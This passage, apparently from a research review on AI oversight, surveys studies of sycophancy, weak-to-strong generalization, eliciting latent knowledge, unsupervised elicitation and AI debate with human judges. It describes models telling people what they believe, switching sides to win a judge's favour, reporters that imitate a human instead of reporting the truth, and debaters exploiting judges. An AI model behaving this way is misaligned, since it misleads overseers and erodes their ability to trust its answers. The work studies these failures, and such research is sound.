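Raters in HH-RLHF rewarded agreement mainly when it was deserved, but Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own questions, rewarded it most when it was not. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person asks and rates, although the datasets differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery. They add that raters of a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded.

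Most of the claims in these collections are probably not surprising truths. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing such truths with 266 common misconceptions. They ranked these by how likely Claude 2 thought each was to be true, with the most believable counted as the hardest. For each one, they produced a response that agreed with the user and one that explained the error. Five crowd workers without internet access then chose between the two. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to take a correction personally. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

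The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human preferences, showed a similar pattern. It scored the agreeable response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Good explanations therefore helped a great deal, as the previous section's arithmetic would suggest, but they helped least where the false belief was most plausible.

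Sharma and colleagues also tested which responses this reward model would select. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception, and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a truthful response about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model gave its highest score to an untruthful response even though a truthful one was available.

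This doesn't prove that training on such scores created the sycophancy. Some forms did increase during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present at the start, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. In a different test, where the responses came from a model that hadn't been told to be sycophantic, selecting for high scores reduced some forms of sycophancy.

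### Choosing the judge's side

A system that tells people what they already believe has to work out what that is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this when their goal is to win an argument.

The researchers began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. They put each question to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times and took the most common answer as the model's stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

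Next, they told each model that it would have to convince a judge who was likely to disagree with its stance, and asked it to choose which side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above revenge would face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. In some runs they told the model that it would debate against a second AI system. In others they told it to expect a consultancy, in which it would argue alone and answer the judge's questions.

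All four models often switched to the side that the judge would favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. The difference was statistically significant in both settings (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancies, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates, so expecting an opponent did not reliably make models keep their own stance.

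The models were instructed to win, so choosing the easier side doesn't show that their beliefs changed. The experiment does show that a model can infer from a short description what a person will find hard to accept, and will use this when its goal is that person's approval. Training on verdicts rewards approval even when no instruction asks for it. But Carro and colleagues didn't train the models on the outcomes. Their questions also had no correct answers, so switching sides could not be an error, and a model may give up a moral opinion more easily than a proof.

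The judge was also a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. Debaters convinced it more often when they argued for their own stance, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have shared the debaters' opinions on most dilemmas, so that debaters arguing for their own stance were also arguing for the side it already favored. It picked the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of its verdicts, depending on the format, regardless of who was arguing. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 rated the arguments that models made against their own stance as clearer and more relevant, which also points away from an advantage for sincerity.

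### Reporting what it knows or what a person would conclude

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the model returned to its own stance as soon as the description of the judge was removed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a worse possibility, in which training produces a system that always answers as a person would.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using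 simple cases in which people can tell what happened and label the answers.

Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. If every label is correct, the two do equally well, much like the two rules in Friedl and colleagues' engineer example. But if people make mistakes, the human simulator does better. For example, if they mislabel 50 of 1,000 cases, a perfect translator matches 950 labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Overseers who reject true conclusions because they disbelieve them would add more of these incorrect labels.

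Better labels don't necessarily solve the problem. The developers could ask the person who operated the vault, who knows about any trick they played. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could then simulate a more careful person, who checks for every trick a human could think of, and it would still give wrong answers about tricks that no human would understand. AI assistants would help people understand more tricks, but not all of them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could also pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

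Christiano and colleagues discard a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. This is a sensible way to look for a method that always works, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary method fails in practice.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting small models stand in for human overseers. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives the ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

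(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that ignored all the supervisor's mistakes would score 1. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 95%, a student that is right 82.5% of the time has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
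| --- | --- |
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is good evidence that they weren't simply copying. But they did worst on the last task, training a reward model, which is the task closest to how developers use human verdicts. With the accuracies above, recovering 10% of the gap would raise a student from 70% to only 72.5%.

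The students did copy some errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as if it learned the task and then the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

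Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Later theoretical work also finds that training for too long can be harmful. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple pair of networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student first corrects wrong labels and can then get worse with more training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against overtraining, and proves that the student's accuracy depends on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is. A well-calibrated supervisor is right about 80%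 of the time when it is 80% confident, unlike the people who wrote to vos Savant, whose confidence did not match their accuracy.

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still tend to perform worse than models trained on correct answers. It also cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels disrupted learning entirely when the test questions differed from the training questions. Its remedy uses a model's internal activity to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are reliable.

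### What if the errors are easy to predict?

Burns and colleagues suspected that their students did well partly because a small model's mistakes are hard to imitate. In further experiments, they kept the supervisor's error rate the same and changed which examples it got wrong.

In one of these, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a language model computes when it reads a science question. The supervisor used only some of these numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any answer the supervisor gave. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, leaving just as many errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a predictable supervisor. The student removed these errors but kept the supervisor's predictable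 mistakes, so it was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added.

If the same holds for people, training would correct slips of attention but not shared misconceptions. Suppose overseers give wrong verdicts on 30% of questions, 10% through slips and 20% because they share a false belief. A student that followed the same pattern would be right on 80% of questions, however many verdicts it trained on.

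Another experiment made the supervisor trivial to imitate by ending each prompt with the supervisor's opinion, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The share of the gap that students recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the reward for confidence. The prompt resembles a test for sycophancy, and the students had learned from the labels to agree with the stated opinion.

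Shared disbelief lies between these extremes. The overseer's opinion isn't in the prompt, but a model can learn it from its training text. Burns and colleagues say their main experiments may understate how much a model would copy from people, because their student models may have had no easy way to represent a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. That should help if the student is confident of the truth, but could do harm if it has already learned the bias.

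Some evidence suggests that models learn less from a verdict alone than from a wrong explanation. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to reproduce students' misconceptions. The models didn't acquire the misconceptions without the intermediate steps of the students' solutions, however much data they saw. Models that learned to imitate a particular student became worse at solving problems correctly. An overseer who marks an answer wrong provides no steps, so a model may have difficulty learning a faulty method from that feedback. But a model could more easily learn a single conventional answer, because that requires no method.

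### Can training do without people's labels?

If the trouble comes from people's verdicts, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score

*U* = *αP* − *I*

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is high when the labels follow a single idea the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. *I* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. *α* sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

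Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct answers for school mathematics and for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models are much better than people at guessing the sex of a blog post's author, and on this task the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

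The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because it shows that a model can identify surprising truths without anyone approving them. But people had already refuted these misconceptions in writing, and the model's training data probably included many of the refutations. The method can only bring out ideas that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) implies the same limit, since it explains the success of such methods by saying that they favour whatever labels the original model can predict most easily. If most of that model's training text repeats a misconception, those labels may be the conventional ones.

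In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something other than truth is prominent. They gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by correctness.

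Removing the overseer's verdicts doesn't remove people's opinions from the model, which has already learned them from text. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, which are old and small by current standards, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. They also did not test methods that retrain the whole model. Stronger systems may well do better.

### Does the model still know the truth?

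If training makes a model give the conventional answer, the model might lose track of the truth, or it might retain it but say something else. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, although the training used false answers rather than people's verdicts.

Researchers trained copies of the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, ranging from slightly wrong to nonsensical. When asked similar questions afterwards, the models gave wrong answers of the kind they had learned. But when they had to choose from a list, they still gave the true answer a higher probability. The results were less clear from a probe, a simple classifier used to find signs of truth in a model's internal activity. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well the probe could distinguish them from true ones.

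As a side effect, the more strongly the original model had disbelieved the training answers, the more often the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The rate rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

The researchers then trained models on false versions of 12 facts from the news. For one version of the data, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For another, they described a world in which it was true. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of the resulting models seemed to accept the falsehood internally. Models trained on the first version retained more of the truth, and the models that retained most of it were the most misaligned.

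A conventional answer is plausible by definition, so training a model to give it might be more like training on the mildly wrong mathematics than on the nonsense. But a model that could prove the unpopular answer would strongly disbelieve the conventional one. If the results carry over, overseers who kept rejecting its proof could do damage well beyond that one question.

### The missing experiment

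No published experiment seems to have trained a model on verdicts from people who disbelieve a known truth and then checked whether the model stops asserting it. The closest work with real human feedback is another study by Wen and others, cited by Canavan and colleagues, in which training on that feedback made models more convincing to people but not more accurate. That study concerns errors people failed to notice, so it doesn't test what happens when they reject a truth.

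The Monty Hall problem would suit such an experiment because most people still reject the correct answer, though a less famous puzzle would be better if the model's training data included hundreds of explanations of Monty Hall. One copy of the model would train on the verdicts of people who think the correct answer is absurd. A second copy would train on the same number of wrong verdicts, spread randomly across all the questions. If only the first copy stopped giving the correct answer, the cause would be the shared disbelief rather than the number of mistakes.

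## Can argument bring a doubting judge to accept the truth?

Argument can sometimes bring a doubting judge to accept the truth. In two experiments, 45% and 35% of the human judges who began with the wrong answer changed to the right one after two AI systems argued about the question. A single AI adviser corrected about as many judges, but it also misled far more of those who began with the right answer.

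### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue in front of a person:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

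After training, a developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer without running the debate.

The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false answer has to defend every claim that supports it, while the opponent needs to find only one that the judge can recognise as false.

When the truth is counterintuitive, debate also lets a system answer the judge's doubts and narrow the disagreement to a claim the judge can check. Suppose one system says that switching doors in the Monty Hall problem wins 2/3 of the time, and the other says 1/2. The first asks the judge to imagine 300 games in which the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 100 times. The host opens door 3 in about 50 of the games with the car behind door 1, and he has to open it in all 100 with the car behind door 2. Switching therefore wins 100 of the roughly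 150 games in which he opens door 3. To keep defending 1/2, the second system must dispute one of these numbers, perhaps by claiming that the host opens door 3 in only 50 of the games with the car behind door 2. Even a judge who still finds 2/3 implausible can see that this is wrong, because in the other 50 games the host would have to reveal the car.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, one AI system or person defends an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The judge questions this consultant and then accepts or rejects the answer. Consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary training, in which nobody argues against the answer the overseer is judging.

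Whether lies are easy to refute depends on the judge as well as the debaters. A skilled debater with a correct but unconventional answer will lose if the judge always prefers the conventional one. In a 2019 essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that training AI systems on human judgement raises questions about human reasoning and bias that only experiments on people can answer.

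Most early experiments didn't test whether argument can persuade a judge who doubts the truth. Michael and colleagues asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read, and judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Someone who has never read a story has little reason to find a fact about it absurd. A 2019 project at OpenAI was an exception, using human debaters and simple but counterintuitive physics questions. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe its aim as finding ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts.

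### Judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges based on their beliefs. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. Judges could ask questions but couldn't open the sources GPT-4o quoted, and the researchers had deliberately included some misinformation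 among these sources. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Final accuracy was 10 points higher after debates than after consultancies. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports the same COVID-19 figures, adds climate claims, and puts debate's advantage at 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

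These comparisons may make debate look better than it is. The researchers ran all the consultancies first, then invited back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges' first answers were only slightly better in the debates, so the selected group probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

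General beliefs about COVID-19 had little effect on first answers, since sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges before hearing any argument. The sessions in which the judge started out wrong about the particular claim are therefore a better test of how people respond to a truth they disbelieve.

### Being corrected and being misled

For consultancies, Rahman and colleagues give the results for each combination of judge and consultant:

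| Judge's first answer | Consultant defended | Sessions | Judge ended up right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49% |

Three quarters of the judges who initially disagreed with a correct consultant changed their minds, compared with about half of those who were initially right and faced a wrong consultant. Consultants still misled more of the judges who disagreed with them (71) than they corrected (62), because more judges had started out right than wrong.

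As with the syllogisms, a judge who lowers the threshold for accepting an argument accepts more surprising truths but also more falsehoods. To accept more truths and fewer falsehoods, a judge has to get better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The sceptics in this experiment seem to have been somewhat better at this than the mainstream judges. They switched to a correct consultant's side 72% of the time and to a wrong consultant's 39% of the time, compared with 78% and 61% for mainstream judges. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only 40 to 76 sessions.

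In a debate, both the true claim and the false claim face an opponent. The published percentages imply that judges who began wrong ended up right in 74 of 165 debates (45%) and 79 of 173 consultancies (46%). Debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges who began right. They ended up wrong in 43 of 283 debates (15%) but 85 of 275 consultancies (31%).

The results also varied with how sure the judge had been:

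| Confidence in first answer | Wrong judges corrected: debate | Wrong judges corrected: consultancy | Right judges misled: debate | Right judges misled: consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 40 | 62% | 54% | 12% | 41% |
| 40 to 70 | 50% | 47% | 20% | 36% |
| Above 70 | 33% | 42% | 13% | 27% |

The judges who were wrong and highly confident most closely resemble an overseer who finds the truth absurd. Debate corrected 33% of them and consultancy 42%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). These results give no evidence that debate is better at overcoming firm disbelief, and it may be worse.

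Whether an overseer should prefer debate therefore depends on how often the system is right when the two disagree. The next table applies the switching rates from this experiment to systems of different quality and shows the percentage of disagreements in which the overseer would end up right. In the debate column, one debater defends the system's answer and the other defends the overseer's.

| System is right in | Overseer never switches | Consultancy | Debate | Overseer always defers |
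| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37% of disagreements (as in the experiment) | 63 | 59 | 70 | 37 |
| 50% | 50 | 62 | 65 | 50 |
| 70% | 30 | 67 | 57 | 70 |
| 89% | 11 | 72 | 49 | 89 |

The last row matches the earlier example, in which the system is right 95% of the time and the overseer 70%. In that case, debate would leave the overseer wrong about half the time, and nearly all of those errors would be false rejections.

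This extrapolates from one experiment with an old model, and better debaters might defend the truth more successfully. It also doesn't make consultancy safe, because an overseer rarely knows how often a system is right when they disagree, and a system that could win half of its arguments for false claims might start making more of them. Still, it suggests that debate looks better in experiments where the AI system is wrong half the time than it would with a system that is usually right.

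### When the truth conflicts with a wider belief

People often doubt a claim because it contradicts something more general that they take for granted. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They first asked people about a general topic, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound. They then asked about a related detail, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and then lost interest. The ban is real, but someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist has good reason to doubt it.

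General beliefs mattered much more here than in the COVID-19 experiment. Before the debate, people with the correct general belief were right about the detail 62% of the time, and people with the false one 20% of the time. Each person then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among the 92 people who read debates, and went from 51% to 49% among the 80 who questioned a single copy.

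The results are strikingly similar to those of Rahman and colleagues:

| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

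In both experiments, debate helped judges who were already right stay right, but it didn't correct more of the mistaken ones. Flaws in the first experiment can't explain the whole pattern, because in the second experiment each judge saw only one debate or consultancy, and nobody selected the debate judges for their earlier performance.

A false general belief did not make people noticeably harder to correct. Of the 36 people who held one and began wrong about the detail, 13 changed to the right answer. Of the 18 who began wrong about the detail but had a correct general belief, 6 did. But these beliefs were weak, and vos Savant's correspondents were much surer of theirs. The researchers had deliberately chosen topics that most people know little about, and judges' average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100.

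Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one detail and then answered a question about a different one. If the debate had convinced them that supersonic aircraft exist, they should have done better on the second question too. They answered it correctly 58% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing.

Judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether a consultancy had helped. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, confidence rose from 57 to 73, the largest rise for any format with a single judge, while accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues assessed judges' confidence using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The score improved from 0.272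 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. A person who has talked with a lone consultant may therefore be both wrong and harder to correct.

Adding judges helped only when most of them didn't hold the false belief. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. Overall, the majority was right 63% of the time. In groups where most members held the false general belief, it was right 42% of the time, up from 19% before the debate. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with each other afterwards, which barely changed their accuracy.

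Debate had mixed effects on AI judges told to adopt a false general belief. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%. A model that stays wrong may just be following the instruction to hold the belief, so these figures are weak evidence of how a doubting person would respond.

### Winning by appealing to what the judge already believes

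One debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment shows how a debater can turn disbelief to its advantage. The debater defending the false claim about supersonic flight argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." To a judge who already thinks no such aircraft existed, this sounds decisive, even though the opponent has just described Concorde.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer in some debates. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Voudouris and others find that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The original proposal had judges vote against any debater caught lying, but an appeal to a shared belief is hard to punish this way because it may contain no lie. A debater can honestly say, for example, that a claim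 sounds absurd.

If judges reward such appeals, training will encourage them. Judges who began wrong sided with the false answer in 55% of Rahman and colleagues' debates and 65% of Carro and colleagues'. A system that faced only judges like these would win more often by defending the false answer. But most questions divide judges, and those who begin right usually stay right. If a share *x* of judges begin wrong, then at the first experiment's rates, judges choose the true answer with probability of about 0.85 − 0.40*x*, which falls below one half when more than 87% of them begin wrong. At the second experiment's rates, the threshold is 73%.

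Both thresholds are rough, but they show which misconceptions a debate might overcome. If judges split like the letters vos Savant received from universities, with 65% against her, the correct answer would win most debates and training would favour it. If they split like the letters from the public, with 92% against her, the conventional answer would win.

Having an opponent may not move this threshold much. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges who began wrong accepted the truth 75% of the time and the falsehood 81% of the time. For judges who began right, the figures were 90% and 51%. A lone consultant free to choose its answer would therefore do better arguing for the falsehood once about 86% of judges began wrong, almost the same threshold as in debate. Below the threshold, debate gives a stronger incentive to tell the truth than consultancy does. When half the judges begin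 wrong, the truth beats the falsehood by 65% to 35% in debates, while a consultant succeeds 82% of the time with the truth and 66% with the falsehood.

One reply to the objection is that the opponent can address the judge's mistaken belief directly. A system defending the answer 2/3 in the Monty Hall problem can tell the judge that the two closed doors look equally likely to almost everyone, then explain what that intuition leaves out. This gives the judge a reason to distrust a first impression. Whether this works depends on how well the judge follows the explanation. Paul Erdős, for example, rejected a correct explanation from a friend.

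Some evidence also suggests that the pressure to persuade favours the truth when there are two debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) generated several arguments at each turn and kept those a judge model was most likely to approve. This improved debaters' arguments for correct answers more than their arguments for wrong ones, and judges became more accurate. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Recchia and colleagues connect this to people's tendency to accept what a strong adviser tells them.

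However, the debates in that experiment were about written stories, and the debaters could quote the text. Someone defending a false answer about a story has less to quote. On a question like the Monty Hall problem, most people's intuition favors the false answer, so more persuasive debaters might not help judges reach the true answer in the same way.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debaters do more damage when they know what the judge believes. They used AI judges that imitated the people in their study, including their beliefs about COVID-19. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew these beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't, so the knowledge did no visible harm. But the researchers had assigned each debater a side, whereas the models in the earlier experiment chose their own and often moved to the one the judge would favour.

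Training could also teach debaters to exploit judges in ways that untrained debaters don't. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that trained debaters with AI judges. In the study by Wells and others, training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the study by Kenton and others, debate training produced less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training with AI feedback. Neither study used human judges who shared a false belief, which would test the objection most directly.

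All of these replies assume that one debater defends the truth. The original rules let both systems state the same answer, so if both have learned that judges reject the truth on some question, both may give the conventional answer. They could also give two different wrong answers. Elasky and Nakasako found that an AI judge was especially easy to mislead when both debaters had the wrong solution to a programming problem. In these cases, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after a consultancy. They suggest the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

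Debate may also become less reliable as systems get further ahead of their overseers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games declined as the overseen system became stronger. A strong debater can build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the false step. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can then only guess where the error is, so it has nothing specific to show the judge.

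## What happens when the disbelieved conclusion is one step in a larger evaluation?

Overseers can reject a long argument because they disbelieve one step, even if they accept all the others. Breaking the argument into smaller steps can help, because a surprising leap may become several steps that each look ordinary, but it can also lead overseers to accept a flawed argument.

Overseers split up work that is too large for anyone to judge whole. In recursive evaluation, people judge the parts and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second AI system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing what it does, the second disputes a call to a software library, and they end up disagreeing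 about which version of the library the program uses. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

### One surprising step in five

Suppose an argument has five steps, and overseers accept it only if they accept every step. The table uses acceptance rates from Experiment 3 of Evans and colleagues' syllogism study and treats verdicts on different steps as independent.

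| The five steps | Overseers accept all five |
| --- | --- |
| All valid and believable | 0.91⁵ = 62% |
| Four valid and believable, one valid but disbelieved | 0.91⁴ × 0.53 = 36% |
| Four valid and believable, one invalid but believable | 0.91⁴ × 0.67 = 46% |

The flawed argument in the last row passes more often than the sound one above it. It is reasonable to assume the verdicts are independent, because in that experiment a participant's verdict on one disbelieved valid argument barely predicted their verdict on another. If the verdicts were positively correlated, the sound argument could pass more often, but never more than 53% of the time, the acceptance rate for the step accepted least often.

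Length alone also makes a correct argument less likely to pass. An argument with twenty believable steps would pass only 15% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses the trade-off that arises because each extra check gives a person another chance to catch a false claim and another chance to reject a true one. In one of its examples, a false claim passes a correctly performed check 20% of the time. The person performs the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and gets slightly less reliable with each further check. If the developer will tolerate 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, any review of 2 to 11 checks meets both limits. But if every review had to include a step that the person judges correctly only 53% of the time, no length could guarantee meeting the limit on false rejections.

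The research organisation Ought (2020) tested recursive evaluation with people on 49 claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read each review and supported a true or false claim about it with subclaims and short quotes, and another expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step, and an argument failed if any of its steps did. With settings chosen to keep false acceptances low, the procedure accepted 1 of the 25 false claims but only 10 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose these settings after seeing the data, so a fresh test would probably give worse results.

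Judges who saw only the main claims, without any evidence, gave both true and false ones a median probability of 50%, so disbelief can't explain why 14 true claims were rejected. Some of the true claims rested on indirect evidence. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quote would convey that. The experts also made mistakes in building the arguments. A surprising step would raise a false rejection rate that was already high.

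### Does asking more people help?

Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it strengthens whatever opinion most judges share. The next table shows how often a majority of nine judges would accept a step if each judge accepted it independently at the rate shown.

| Kind of step | One judge accepts | Majority of nine accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, believable | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Invalid, believable | 67% | 86% |
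| Valid, disbelieved (Experiment 3) | 53% | 57% |
| Valid, disbelieved (Experiment 1) | 46% | 40% |

At the rate from Experiment 1, a larger panel is less likely to accept the true step. A majority of 101 judges would accept it only about 21% of the time. Voting also lets more flawed steps through if they are believable.

Ought collected at least four judgements on each step, hoping that pooling them would smooth out mistakes. The judges disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on the pooling rule. Under the rule used for the figures above, a step in effect failed if its most sceptical judge gave it less than about a 23% chance of being right. Adding judges under such a rule makes a surprising but correct step more likely to fail, because any one of them might find it absurd.

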